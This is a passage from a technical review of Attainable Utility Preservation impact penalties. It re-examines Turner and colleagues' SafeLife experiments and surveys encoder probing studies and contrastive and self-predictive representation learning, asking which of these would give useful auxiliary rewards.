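The published hyperparameter table lists the penalty's strength, $\lambda$, as fixed at 0.001 for the projection and rising to 0.1 for the VAE. These values can't be compared directly, because the two auxiliary rewards are in different units. The 2019 version of AUP had a scaling term that avoided this problem, but the 2020 version lacks it. The divergence term in the VAE's objective keeps most of its outputs within a few units of 0. The projection multiplies each pixel by a weight between 0 and 1 and adds up the results, so 100 pixels going from black to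 white would change it by about 50. Multiplying that change by 0.001 gives a penalty of 0.05, while a change of 1 in the VAE's output, multiplied by 0.1, gives 0.1. The two penalties could therefore have been similar in size, but they could also have been very different, and Turner and colleagues don't report how large they were.

The projection is also unrepresentative of random features. Its weights are all positive, with an average of 0.5, so it mostly measures the total brightness of the screen. It falls by about 50 if a pattern of 100 white pixels disappears from a black background, but typically changes by only about 4 if the pattern moves to a different place, because the gains and losses mostly cancel. Weights centred on 0, or a random convolutional network, would not have this bias, so a poor result for this projection is weak evidence about them.

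The published paper contradicts itself about how well the projection does in append-spawn. It says that DQN and the projection "both do extremely poorly", but four sentences later it reports that the projection matches the VAE on reward and removes 48% of PPO's side effects. Turner's 2022 thesis reprints both statements.

The second is more likely to be right. It gives a specific figure, and the paper's discussion section agrees with it, stating that the projection worked well on append-spawn and reduced side effects only slightly elsewhere. In the earlier version, the projection "completely fails to learn" this task, so the negative sentence may be left over from before Turner and colleagues updated the results. (This is a guess, and it doesn't fit perfectly, because the sentence also mentions DQN, which the earlier version didn't include.)

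If the 48% is correct, the projection left 52% of PPO's side effects on the only task with spawners and the VAE left 39%, with equal reward. That gap is small given how much the results vary between sets of levels. The VAE left the smallest share of PPO's side effects in append-still-easy, the only task on which Turner and colleagues tuned their settings. So the experiment is decent evidence that a VAE penalty can work, but weak evidence that it works better than random features.

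### Latent size and number of levels

Turner and colleagues also varied the latent size and the number of training levels in append-still-easy. The table below gives the side effect score for each combination, with the reward in brackets. Each entry is an average over 15 runs.

| Training levels | PPO | 1 latent feature | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.25 (31.4) | 2.19 (30.9) | 2.52 (32.1) | 2.91 (35.4) | 2.49 (25.6) |
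| 16 | 4.45 (31.6) | 2.89 (25.3) | 3.41 (30.7) | 4.25 (28.1) | 3.95 (27.9) |
| 32 | 4.12 (33.5) | 3.01 (25.5) | 3.39 (27.7) | 3.93 (29.3) | 4.05 (26.9) |
| New level every episode | 5.04 (32.1) | 3.93 (26.1) | 4.22 (30.7) | 3.95 (32.0) | 4.16 (29.5) |

As a rule of thumb, disturbing a pattern adds about 4 to the score, so with eight levels PPO disturbs roughly one pattern per episode, and the default VAE penalty reduces this to about one every two episodes. The VAE penalty's score in this sweep is 52% of PPO's, but the main test found 27.8% for the same task and nominal settings. The sweep used three sets of levels where the main test used four, and it averaged the last 100 episodes of each run. The paper also gives the sweep's starting value of $\lambda$ as 0.01 in one sentence and 0.001 in another. A reviewer of Turner and colleagues' submission had called a similar mismatch "very suspicious"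 when the sweep counted only the final episode of each run and the main chart showed a rolling average. Turner and colleagues changed this, but a gap remains, probably mainly because of the choice of levels.

Every VAE setting has a lower side effect score than PPO with the same number of levels, though sometimes only slightly (4.05 against 4.12). A single latent feature gives the lowest score in every row. This was unexpected, because more features should capture more kinds of damage, and the VAE had 16 in the preliminary SafeLife run described in the blog post *Attainable Utility Preservation*.

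Turner and colleagues found that agents had more trouble learning to pursue rewards built from larger latents, which probably left them with inaccurate auxiliary Q-functions. As a reviewer of their submission objected, this makes it impossible to separate the effect of latent size from the effect of a badly learned value. We therefore can't conclude that smaller latents make better penalties. A 64-feature latent might cover more changes and still produce a worse penalty because the Q-network estimates its reward's value poorly.

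With weights drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a reward built from 64 latent features should also vary about 4.6 times as much as the output of a one-feature encoder. This assumes that all the features are in use and vary independently by about one unit each. At the same $\lambda$, the larger variation should strengthen the penalty and reduce side effects, but side effects rose, which fits with the idea that the values were poor.

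The advantage of a single feature also shrinks as the number of levels grows. With one feature, side effects rise from 52% of PPO's with eight levels to 78% when every episode uses a new level, and the reward falls from 98% of PPO's to 81%. Turner and colleagues speculate that one number can't properly encode that many levels, which makes the auxiliary reward noisier and harder to learn. With new levels every episode, 16 features give almost the same side effect score as one (3.95 against 3.93) and nearly all of PPO's reward. Using 16 features therefore looks like the better choice for an agent that will keep meeting new situations, though the evidence is a single row of a table with no error bars.

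### More rewards and stronger penalties

The other two sweeps kept eight levels and one latent feature:

| Setting | Side effect score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Default: final $\lambda$ of 0.1, one auxiliary reward | 2.19 | 30.9 |
| Final $\lambda$ of 0.5 | 0.99 | 12.1 |
| Final $\lambda$ of 1 | 0.34 | 3.2 |
| Final $\lambda$ of 5 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| Two auxiliary rewards | 2.42 | 29.6 |
| Four auxiliary rewards | 3.77 | 9.6 |
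| Eight auxiliary rewards | 1.27 | 0.2 |

A stronger penalty prevents more side effects mainly by making the agent do less. At a final $\lambda$ of 0.1, the agent causes about 0.07 points of side effects for each point of reward. This rises to 0.08 at 0.5 and 0.11 at 1, not far below the 0.14 of PPO with no penalty. At 5, the agent stops moving. Of the values in the sweep, 0.1 is the best, but the next one up is five times larger, so it's hard to know how wide the range of good values is.

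Adding more auxiliary rewards didn't help in SafeLife, which surprised Turner and colleagues because extra rewards had reduced side effects in the gridworlds without hurting performance. This may be because the added rewards were all the same. According to the paper, when the VAE has one latent feature, the auxiliary reward is the encoder's output. Two, four or eight auxiliary rewards would then be copies of one reward, each with its own separately trained Q-network. If so, the sweep didn't test whether a more varied set of goals helps.

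It doesn't explain why the task reward collapsed, though. Averaging eight estimates of the same quantity should give a penalty about as large as a single estimate would. If the code summed the penalties instead of averaging them, eight rewards would act like a final $\lambda$ of 0.8, which would account for much of the lost reward. But then four rewards should have led to fewer side effects than one, not more. Turner and colleagues leave the question open and suggest that better tools for interpreting the auxiliary Q-functions would help.

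### Why would one reward be enough?

The default agent's single auxiliary reward was unrelated to green cells, yet the agent still disturbed fewer of them. Turner and colleagues explain this with the general idea behind AUP, that values are strongly correlated across rewards, so destroying a pattern will usually lower the value of whichever goal the designer picked. A reviewer of their submission found this unconvincing, partly because it conflates how much the effect varies between auxiliary rewards with how much it varies between actions.

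The same reviewer asked about using the task reward itself as the auxiliary reward. Turner and colleagues tried it, and both the reward and the side effects were about the same as for PPO, because changes in the agent's ability to earn the task reward didn't correlate with damage to green patterns. This seems to be the most informative result about the correlation hypothesis. If breaking a pattern lowered the value of nearly every goal, the task reward should have worked too. The correlation must hold for only some rewards, so the choice of encoder matters after all. The projection could have tested this further, but unfortunately it was run with a different $\lambda$.

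Their other hypothesis is that the penalty acts as a shaping reward, an extra signal that guides an agent towards good behaviour sooner than the task reward would. In append-still-easy, PPO takes 2 million steps to converge. The agent with the VAE penalty doesn't start on the task until step 1.1 million, but it matches PPO by step 2.5 million, after only 1.4 million steps of practice. It starts as a new agent, so it can't be using skills from the auxiliary phase. Shaping could explain why the penalty didn't reduce reward on three of the four tasks, but it normally requires some knowledge of the task, and nobody has shown where a VAE trained on random play would get it. The penalized agent also earned less than PPO on append-still, so the effect, whatever its cause, isn't reliable.

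### Beyond the training levels

In the main test, Turner and colleagues scored each agent on the eight levels it had trained on. They continued three runs per task to 15 million steps to see whether the agent would learn to exploit its single auxiliary reward. Side effects fell by 24% in append-still-easy, 53% in append-still and 12% in prune-still-easy, but rose by 17% in append-spawn.

In other SafeLife work, *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright, 2020) scored agents on 100 levels they had never trained on. SARL trains a second agent purely to avoid side effects and penalizes the main agent when its choice of actions differs from the second agent's, without using auxiliary rewards. The second agent learns from SafeLife's own step-by-step measure of side effects, which the VAE penalty doesn't use, so the two methods' scores wouldn't be directly comparable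 even on the same levels.

Miret and colleagues found the same trade-off as in the $\lambda$ sweep. Their results depended heavily on the penalty's weight, and agents that caused few side effects often did little at all. They also found that a safe agent trained on one task could restrain agents on other tasks without further training. A VAE-based auxiliary reward doesn't depend on the task either, so designers could perhaps reuse one auxiliary Q-function in the same way. Turner and colleagues came closest to this in append-spawn, where they trained the encoder and the auxiliary Q-function on two tasks together.

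Reviewers of Turner and colleagues' submission were enthusiastic, and the meta-review called the results significant and novel. But one reviewer doubted that the method would carry over to realistic settings, which may have no obvious no-op and where long random exploration may be impractical. There seems to be no published replication. The GitHub user udeepam adapted the method to Procgen, a collection of randomly generated video games, in *Auxiliary Utility Preservation*, but published only the code.

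## Which changes in the world does each encoder register?

SafeLife's side effect score only tracks green cells, so it doesn't measure what else an auxiliary reward responds to. Probing studies give better evidence by testing what information a frozen encoder's output contains. In Atari games, contrastive encoders did best on these tests and variational autoencoders did about as badly as untrained networks, but results from newer studies in other environments sometimes differ. An impact penalty can also respond to changes that never appear in the encoder's output, and these tests don't detect them.

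### Two routes into the penalty

A change to the world can affect an auxiliary value by altering the latent features themselves or by altering which feature values the agent can still reach.

The corridor has five cells, numbered 0 to 4. The encoder outputs $x/4$, where $x$ is the agent's cell, and ignores everything else. The auxiliary reward at each step is this output, the discount is 0.9, and the agent stands at cell 2. If the way right is open, the best plan is to walk to cell 4 and stay there, which is worth

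$$0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.75 + \frac{0.9^2 \times 1}{1 - 0.9} = 0.5 + 0.675 + 8.1 = 9.275$$

Now suppose the agent knocks a crate into cell 3 and the crate gets stuck. The agent can do no better than stay at cell 2 and collect 0.5 forever, which is worth $0.5/(1-0.9) = 5$. The encoder contains no information about crates, but the value has fallen by 4.275, so AUP penalizes the action. (The comparison with the no-op starts one step earlier, so the difference in Q-values is $0.9 \times 4.275 \approx 3.85$.)

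The agent incurs no penalty for breaking a vase on a shelf beside the corridor, because breaking it changes neither the encoder's output nor where the agent can walk. To penalize this, the encoder would need a feature that responds to the vase. If a second feature with a weight of 0.5 were 1 while the vase is intact and 0 once it is broken, breaking the vase would lower the state's value by 5.

The direction of the reward also matters. With a reward of $1 - x/4$, the best plan is to go left, which is worth 9.275 with or without the crate at cell 3. That crate therefore adds no penalty, though a crate stuck at cell 1 would. Of three possible changes (a crate at cell 3, a crate at cell 1 and a broken vase), either reward alone detects one, and the two together detect both crates but not the vase. In their SafeLife runs with several latent features, Turner and colleagues drew only positive weights,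 so every reward favoured high values of every feature. Allowing negative weights would be easy, but nobody seems to have tested it.

A large change in the encoder's output can still lower the value only slightly if the change is easy to undo. For example, stepping left from cell 2 to cell 1 halves the output but lowers the value by only 0.68 under the original reward.

Some features are useless for a penalty however well the encoder captures them. For example, a wall clock shows the same time whether the agent acts or does nothing, so a reward based on it has the same value either way.

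### Probing encoders in Atari games

The broadest comparison is *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (Anand, Racah and colleagues, 2019). It used the source code of 22 games to find where each one stores its important variables in memory. This produced 308 labelled variables, such as the position of the ball in Pong and which bricks are left in Breakout.

They trained each encoder on frames from an agent that acted at random, then froze it and trained linear probes on its outputs. The encoders shared one convolutional architecture and had 256 outputs each. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts one variable from weighted sums of these outputs. Its F1 score combines how often a predicted value is correct with what share of the true cases the probe finds, and a perfect score is 1.

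Besides a random network and a VAE, the study tested three other methods:

- Pixel prediction trains a network to draw the next frame.
- Contrastive predictive coding (CPC) trains features to pick out the true later moment from unrelated ones.
- Spatiotemporal DeepInfomax (ST-DIM) is also contrastive, but matches small patches of neighbouring frames as well as whole frames.

The table gives average F1 scores by type of variable. The last column shows scores for an encoder trained on the correct labels, as an upper bound. Always guessing the most common value scores 0.14 overall.

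| Variable | Random network | VAE | Pixel prediction | CPC | ST-DIM | Trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's position | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Small objects | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Other objects | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Score, clock, lives | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Miscellaneous | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
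| Average over games | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

Small objects are hard for every method, but the VAE and pixel prediction do worse on them than the two contrastive methods. Anand and colleagues think this is probably because a method that generates the whole image is penalized very little for leaving out a few pixels. A ball of eight pixels would take up 0.02% of a 160-by-210 Atari frame. This is less of a problem in SafeLife, where a two-by-two block fills 0.6% of the cells the agent sees.

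The row for the agent's position is the relevant one for the second route into the penalty, because an encoder that tracks where the agent is can help protect anything that affects where the agent can go, even objects the encoder ignores. The random network and the VAE are equally poor at tracking the agent's position.

The averages hide large differences between games:

| Game | Random network | VAE | Pixel prediction | CPC | ST-DIM |
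|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Freeway | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Pong | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Space Invaders | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| River Raid | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

The VAE beats the random network in 11 of the 22 games, loses in nine and ties in two. But its average is lower because it wins by at most 0.11 and sometimes loses by much more. In Freeway, the VAE scores 0.01, which is no better than guessing, so it had probably collapsed.

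Meng, Goodwin and colleagues (2024), in *Maximum Manifold Capacity Representations in State Representation Learning*, report that earlier methods worked in Freeway with some random seeds and failed with others. Their contrastive method scores 0.95 in Freeway and averages 0.78 over 19 of the games, compared with 0.72 for ST-DIM. But it has 16,384 outputs to ST-DIM's 256, so the gain isn't purely from better training.

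In Boxing, a contrastive encoder can tell one moment from another by the on-screen clock alone, so it may fail to capture the player's position. CPC's F1 score is 0.79 for the clock but only 0.19 for the player's horizontal position, while the VAE scores 0.03 and 0.33. ST-DIM, which compares patches, largely avoids this problem, scoring 0.92 and 0.56. For an impact penalty, CPC's failure would be worse than the VAE's, because a clock contributes nothing to the penalty.

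Low linear scores don't always mean that the information is missing. A random network scores 0.17 in Pong, but *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Norton, 2026) reports agents that learned to play Pong well using only frozen random features. The networks had 3,136 outputs and saw four frames at a time, and the non-linear layers trained on top could use information that a linear probe would miss. Of three runs with the same settings and different random weights, two won by about 18 points per game and one levelled off at 14. Norton suggests that the random features limit performance. Three runs can't establish that, but if it is true, a random network's coverage depends on which random weights it gets.

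### Newer probing studies

*Reconstruction vs. Prediction Pre-Training of Discrete Video Representations for Continuous Control* (Kosova and Croce, November 2026) reverses the Atari ranking, at least for one kind of predictive encoder. The paper compares two identical encoders trained on the same videos of a simulated walking figure, one to reconstruct the video and the other to predict the latent features of hidden parts of it.

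The study then used linear probes to predict 24 physical quantities, such as the angles and speeds of body parts. The reconstructing encoder scored an $R^2$ (the share of a quantity's variation that the probe explains) of 0.78, and the predictive one scored 0.47. The reconstructing encoder was also more sensitive to random noise in the images, so a penalty based on it might register more real changes but also more irrelevant ones. The study covers a single environment with small models. Its autoencoder also isn't trained to keep its representations close to a preset distribution, as a VAE is, so the result doesn't necessarily carry over to the VAE in SafeLife.

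Moving objects are still hard for newer models. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed two world models trained on Breakout. Both captured the paddle and the game score almost perfectly, with $R^2$ above 0.99, but the best linear $R^2$ for the ball was 0.85 for horizontal position and only 0.58 for vertical. The same probes on raw pixels also reached 0.999 for the paddle but failed completely for the ball, so a high $R^2$ for the paddle is weak evidence about the encoder.

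*Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026) makes a similar point about simulated fluids. A self-predictive encoder beat an untrained one on three probe targets, but two encoders that never saw real physics did as well or better. One had only compared copies of still frames, and the other had trained on flows with made-up dynamics. The self-predictive encoder's lead over the untrained one therefore doesn't show that it learned physics, and a probing study without controls like these can easily give the training method too much credit.

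Most probes are tested on single states, but an impact penalty depends on differences between states. *Delta-JEPA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what a penalty needs by testing whether the change in latent features between two consecutive frames can be used to predict what changed in the scene. Its encoder is also trained to infer the agent's action from this change. The paper compares it with *LeWorldModel*, a self-predictive method without that extra task. The table gives the correlation between the true changes and a linear probe's predictions. In Two-Room an agent moves through a small maze, and in Push-T it pushes a T-shaped block.

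| Change | LeWorldModel | Delta-JEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's position, Two-Room | 0.765 | 0.992 |
| Agent's position, Push-T | 0.954 | 0.995 |
| Block's position, Push-T | 0.966 | 0.927 |
| Block's angle, Push-T | 0.959 | 0.924 |

Learning to recover actions made the features follow the agent more closely and the block slightly less closely. That trade is reasonable for planning but not obviously good for a penalty, since side effects mostly happen to objects. In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, however, Delta-JEPA's single-frame features reveal the cube's position better than LeWorldModel's do (0.983 against 0.765). Neither set of features reveals much about the cube's orientation, so a penalty based on either would probably miss an object being rotated.

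An encoder can also capture the background at the expense of objects. *MotionJEPA* (2026) trained a decoder to reconstruct images from LeWorldModel's features in scenes with a fixed wood-grain background. In two of the environments, the foreground objects were largely missing from the reconstructions.

### Why a decodable variable can still vanish

A variable can be perfectly decodable and still have almost no effect on an auxiliary reward. A probe's weights are fitted to decode each variable as well as possible, while the reward's weights are random and not tuned to detect any particular variable, such as the state of the vase.

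One reason a probe can detect a change that barely affects the reward is that features differ in scale. Suppose one feature changes by 1 when a light comes on and another changes by 0.01 when a vase breaks. A probe can multiply the second feature by 100 and detect every broken vase. But if the reward gives each feature a weight of 0.5, the light changes the reward by 0.5 and the vase changes it by only 0.005. Rescaling the features would fix this case.

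Effects on different features can also partly cancel in the reward. If breaking the vase raises one feature by 0.3 and lowers another by 0.3, the reward changes by $0.3(w_1 - w_2)$. When the weights are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the average size of this change is 0.1, and in 19% of draws it is below 0.03. If both features rose by 0.3, the average would be 0.3. Drawing several rewards reduces this problem, as it does with random projections.

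Differences in scale arise in practice. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) trained a network to report both a single input value, which is easy, and whether the sum of four input values is odd, which is hard. The network learned both perfectly, but the easy property accounted for much more of the variation in its internal features. *Representation biases* (2025) explains that properties learned first tend to account for more of this variation, and that teaching the hard property first narrows the gap. Similarly, the brightness of a room may be easier to learn than whether a machine still works.

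In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) used an environment with one ball that bounces around by itself and another that the agent controls. They measured whether two scenes lie further apart in latent space when a ball's position differs more between them. This matters for a penalty based on random rewards because, with weights centred on 0, the typical change in a random reward is proportional to the latent distance.

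The correlation was 0.40 for the bouncing ball and about 0 for the controlled one. The encoder's outputs varied widely, so it had not collapsed and would have passed a simple check for collapse. But a random reward built from it would mostly track the bouncing ball, which moves regardless of what the agent does, and would hardly respond to the ball the agent can push.

### What the training data leaves out

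Training does not push an encoder to represent something that never varies in its training data, and data from random exploration misses many possible changes. If the agent can move in four directions and must make one particular sequence of six moves to reach a vase, random moves will get it there once in 4,096 attempts on average. An encoder may still respond to its first picture of a broken vase because the pixels are different, but training has done nothing to make that response large or consistent.

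According to *Representation biases*, properties that are more common in the training data tend to take up more of a network's features, so a property's frequency matters as well as its presence. Serious damage is usually rare, at least in data that anyone would want to collect outside a simulator.

The Atari benchmark can't show how serious this problem is, because Anand and colleagues dropped variables that hardly vary in the data (those with an entropy below 0.6). A yes-or-no variable that takes its rarer value in a tenth of frames has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so they would have dropped it. "The vase is broken" would normally be such a variable. Their results were similar when the frames came from a trained agent, but those results also cover only the variables that passed the filter.

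Encoders can also do badly on images that differ from their training data. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Partially Observable Atari Games*, Meng, Goodwin and colleagues (2023) hid 40% of each frame. The average F1 score of an ST-DIM encoder trained on complete frames fell from 0.70 to 0.34, and its score for small objects fell from 0.53 to 0.21. Training the encoder on masked frames raised the average to 0.64. Such training may help designers who know in advance how the images will differ, but it is of little use against damage that nobody anticipated.

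More varied data should help. Kosova and Croce collected videos from four stages of an agent's training, so their encoders trained on both clumsy and competent walking. *LeWorldModel* (2026) lists the model's dependence on data with good coverage as a limitation. The model did worse than two older methods in Two-Room, the simplest environment it was tried in, possibly because the data there has little variety.

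A random network avoids the problem, but the auxiliary Q-function still has to learn from experience, whichever encoder supplies the reward. In the corridor, the penalty for the crate applies only if the Q-network has learned that a crate at cell 3 blocks the way. An agent that has never encountered a stuck crate may keep predicting a value of 9.275.

### Writing the variables by hand

The alternative is to skip the encoder and list the state variables directly. Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen (2025), in *Focused Skill Discovery*, take this approach, though they use the list to train skills and not to define auxiliary rewards. A skill is a learned behaviour, such as fetching a tool, that an agent can later use as a building block. Each focused skill has one or more target variables, $\mathcal{V}$, and trains on the reward

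$$r_{\text{focused}} = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{V}} r_i - \ell$$

The terms $r_i$ reward the skill for controlling its targets. The penalty $\ell$ grows with how much all the other variables differ between the start and end of the skill. Each variable's weight depends on its range, so a variable with large values doesn't dominate. This deals with the scale problem that affects learned features.

One test environment, ForageWorld, has six variables: the agent's position, the amounts of two resources it has collected, and whether each of three plants is still alive. Colaço Carr and colleagues gave agents a reward for collecting the resources and reaching a corner, but not for keeping all the plants alive, which the real task also required. Agents with focused skills still spared the plants, while agents with ordinary skills earned the stated reward but failed the real task.

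The result was similar in MudWorld, where an agent that fetches treasure leaves muddy footprints. Focused skills solved the task with the full reward but failed when the penalty was set to zero, so targeting individual variables isn't enough by itself.

A rival method, DUSDi, discourages skills from having different effects on the other variables. Colaço Carr and colleagues point out that a robot arm could satisfy this objective by knocking over the same cup of coffee with every skill. DUSDi's skills did damage plants in ForageWorld.

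These are small gridworlds in which the agent learns its values in a table. The penalty compares the end of a skill with its start, so it shares the weakness of a starting-state baseline in worlds that change by themselves. AUP doesn't have that weakness, and a designer could use hand-written variables as its $\phi$. No published work seems to test this combination in a large environment.

With a hand-written list, the first route into the penalty covers only the listed variables, so the plants count only if the designer thinks to include them. Writing this list is still easier than listing side effects, because the designer names what can change without deciding which changes would be bad. But the approach also depends on the agent reading the variables accurately. From pixels, even the Atari encoder trained on the correct labels scored only 0.66 for small objects.

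As a compromise, Zhu and colleagues add a small network during training that recovers the positions of chosen objects from the latent features, and they remove it afterwards. With this addition, their encoder's features tracked both balls. A designer would still have to choose the objects, but only for training, and an object detector could supply the positions. The encoder could also keep responding to things that nobody listed, which a purely hand-written $\phi$ can't do.

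## What would contrastive and self-predictive encoders offer?

Contrastive and self-predictive encoders don't need a decoder, so their training puts less emphasis than a variational autoencoder's on whatever fills the most pixels. But if their features stay constant while the agent acts, the penalty is zero and the agent appears to have no side effects, which makes the failure easy to miss. No published AUP experiment seems to use either kind of encoder, so the claims below about penalties and SafeLife are inferred from the encoders' losses and their other uses.

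### The contrastive loss

A contrastive encoder trains on pairs of observations. A positive pair, $x$ and $x^+$, is usually two moments close together in the same episode. Other observations in the training batch serve as negatives, $x^-$. For one pair and $K$ negatives, the most common loss, InfoNCE, is

$$\ell = -\log\frac{e^{f(x,x^+)}}{e^{f(x,x^+)} + \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f(x,x_j^-)}}$$

Here $f$ measures how similar two observations' features are, for example by a dot product. The fraction is the probability of picking the true partner out of $K+1$ candidates. Training raises this probability by pulling the features of nearby moments together and pushing the others apart. With three negatives, a similarity of 2 for the true partner and 0 for the rest gives a probability of 0.71 and a loss of 0.34. Contrastive encoders rarely collapse completely because an encoder with constant output gives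 every candidate the same score, so its loss here would be $\log 4 = 1.39$, no better than guessing.

Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023) show in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* that, to a second-order approximation, the features that minimize the loss come from factorizing a large table of how often each state follows each other state, with later visits discounted. The table describes the behavior of the policy that collected the data, so if that policy acted at random, as in SafeLife, the features summarize where random actions lead.

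### How the negatives shape the features

A contrastive encoder only has to learn enough to separate the positives from the negatives. *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning* (Ziarko, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) shows how badly this can fail in Sokoban, where every episode has its own maze. When the negatives come from other episodes, the wall pattern alone identifies the positive with nearly 100% accuracy. The features of each maze formed a tight cluster, and distances between features barely reflected how many moves separated two states.

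Their remedy is to take some of the negatives from the same episode, where the walls are the same and don't help. Suppose each state consists of a context $c$, which stays fixed for the episode, and a part that changes. If every state reveals its context, then

$$I(x;x^+\mid c) = I(x;x^+) - I(x^+;c)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing tells you about another. Ordinary contrastive training tries to increase the first term on the right. Negatives with the same context subtract the part that comes from the context alone. In practice, Ziarko and colleagues draw more than one positive pair from each episode in a batch, so that some negatives share an episode. Two was a good number in every puzzle they tried, and the resulting features matched distances in moves much better.

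Gulati and Nemenman (2026), in *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, found the same problem in videos of a moving dot and of a real pendulum. They added random noise to the images, redrawn for every frame or fixed for the whole video. When the negatives came from other videos, redrawn noise did little harm beyond making the task harder, but fixed noise raised the error in recovering the dot's position towards that of random guessing. Without noise, the pendulum's features formed a ring that followed its angle. Fixed noise broke the ring into separate clusters, one for each video, and using negatives from the same video restored the ring.

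This fix requires each video to cover a good range of the system's states, since otherwise the negatives are too similar to the positives. It also worked least well when the noise drifted over about the length of a video. Such noise distinguishes early frames from late ones, so encoding it still lowers the loss. This tendency is a nuisance for tracking a dot, but it could be useful for an impact penalty because lasting damage also distinguishes early frames from late ones.

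### Green patterns in SafeLife

In SafeLife, negatives from other levels would train the encoder to tell levels apart. It could use green patterns to do this, but walls are more reliable cues because the agent can't destroy them. A positive pair may also contain one state from before a pattern breaks and one from after. The loss then favours features that stay the same despite the damage, when the penalty needs features that change.

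This shortcut is stronger when there are more levels. With a batch of 256 observations, a constant encoder has a loss of $\log 256 = 5.5$. If every observation comes from a different level, recognizing the level could in principle remove nearly all of this loss. With the eight levels Turner and colleagues used, about 32 of the 255 negatives would come from the same level as the positive pair, so recognizing the level would still leave a loss of about 3.5. To reduce the loss further, the encoder must capture something that varies within a level. The danger is therefore greatest for an agent that gets a new level every episode, which is the more realistic case.

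Drawing negatives from the same episode favors features that change during the episode, such as the agent's position. Features that identify which of 50 places the agent is in can lower the loss by up to $\log 50 = 3.9$. If a green pattern breaks halfway through the episode, a feature that tracks it rules out about half of the negatives and lowers the loss by only $\log 2 = 0.69$. If the pattern is broken for just the last 1% of the episode, the average reduction is about 0.06. An encoder with few features would therefore probably learn to track the agent first and damage much later, if at all.

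The encoder might still represent the static patterns as landmarks. SafeLife centres the view on the agent, so a pattern that never moves on the board shifts within the view as the agent walks, and its position there helps to show where the agent is. Walls and trees can also serve as landmarks, though, so the encoder may not need the patterns. Mixing both kinds of negatives seems best for a penalty, since one kind rewards encoding what is in the level and the other rewards encoding what changes.

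### Predicting the next features

A self-predictive encoder has no negatives. It trains together with a predictor $P$ to minimize

$$\big\lVert P(\phi(s_t), a_t) - \mathrm{sg}\big(\phi(s_{t+1})\big)\big\rVert^2$$

The predictor is trained to predict the next features from the current features and the action. The symbol $\mathrm{sg}$ stands for stop-gradient, so each training step treats the target as fixed and adjusts only the prediction. Many methods also compute the target with a copy of the encoder, whose weights move a small fraction of the way towards the encoder's current weights after each update. If the fraction is 1%, the copy reflects roughly the last hundred updates.

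An encoder that outputs the same $c$ for every observation achieves zero error, because the predictor only has to output $c$. Partial shrinkage also reduces the error; with a linear predictor, halving all the features cuts the squared error to a quarter without improving the predictions. The stop-gradient removes the most direct way to exploit this, which is to move the targets towards the predictions.

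Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022) prove in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* that this can be enough. Let $\Phi$ be a table with a row for each state and a column for each feature. If the predictor is linear and always optimal for the current features, the targets have a stop-gradient, and the encoder changes in infinitely small steps, then $\Phi^\top\Phi$ stays constant throughout training. The proof uses the fact that the errors of a least-squares fit are uncorrelated with its inputs. The update to the features is built from those errors, so it rotates the columns of $\Phi$ without changing their lengths or the angles between them, which prevents columns that start out different from merging.

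Tang and colleagues checked this in 100 small random environments with two features each. Either removing the stop-gradient or adding noise to the predictor made the two features start to align. With learning steps of realistic size, the features tended to collapse partially even when both conditions held. *TD-JEPA* (Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to an encoder that predicts features far into the future, under similarly idealized conditions.

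### What the surviving features track

Let $M$ be the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the policy that collected the data. According to the same theory, if $M$ is symmetric and the data contains all states equally often, training moves the encoder's features towards the leading eigenvectors of $M$. Each eigenvector is a pattern over states that keeps its shape from one step to the next, scaled only by its eigenvalue, so a pattern with an eigenvalue close to 1 fades slowly.

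In the five-cell corridor from earlier, an agent moves left, moves right or stays put, each with probability 1/3. The leading pattern is constant over all cells, with an eigenvalue of 1. The next has an eigenvalue of 0.87 and fades more slowly than the finer patterns. Its values from left to right are 0.95, 0.59, 0, −0.59 and −0.95, so it tracks the agent's position.

The constant pattern matters because every transition matrix has it. In Tang and colleagues' theorem, a feature with the same value in every state has not collapsed, since its column in $\Phi$ has positive length, but it contributes nothing to an impact penalty. With only one latent feature, the theory's optimum is this constant. Turner and colleagues' VAE worked best with one latent feature, so swapping in a self-predictive encoder without changing their settings could disable the penalty. Training doesn't always reach the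 optimum. In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, with two states and one feature, some starting points lead to a feature whose value still differs between the states, which would help here but can't be relied on.

The implication is more encouraging for an encoder with several features, because a preference for slow patterns also leads it to represent permanent damage, as long as the damage happens during the episodes in the data. Suppose a vase stands beside the corridor and the random agent breaks it with 1% probability per step. The pattern that separates "intact" from "broken" has an eigenvalue of 0.99, well above the 0.87 for the agent's position.

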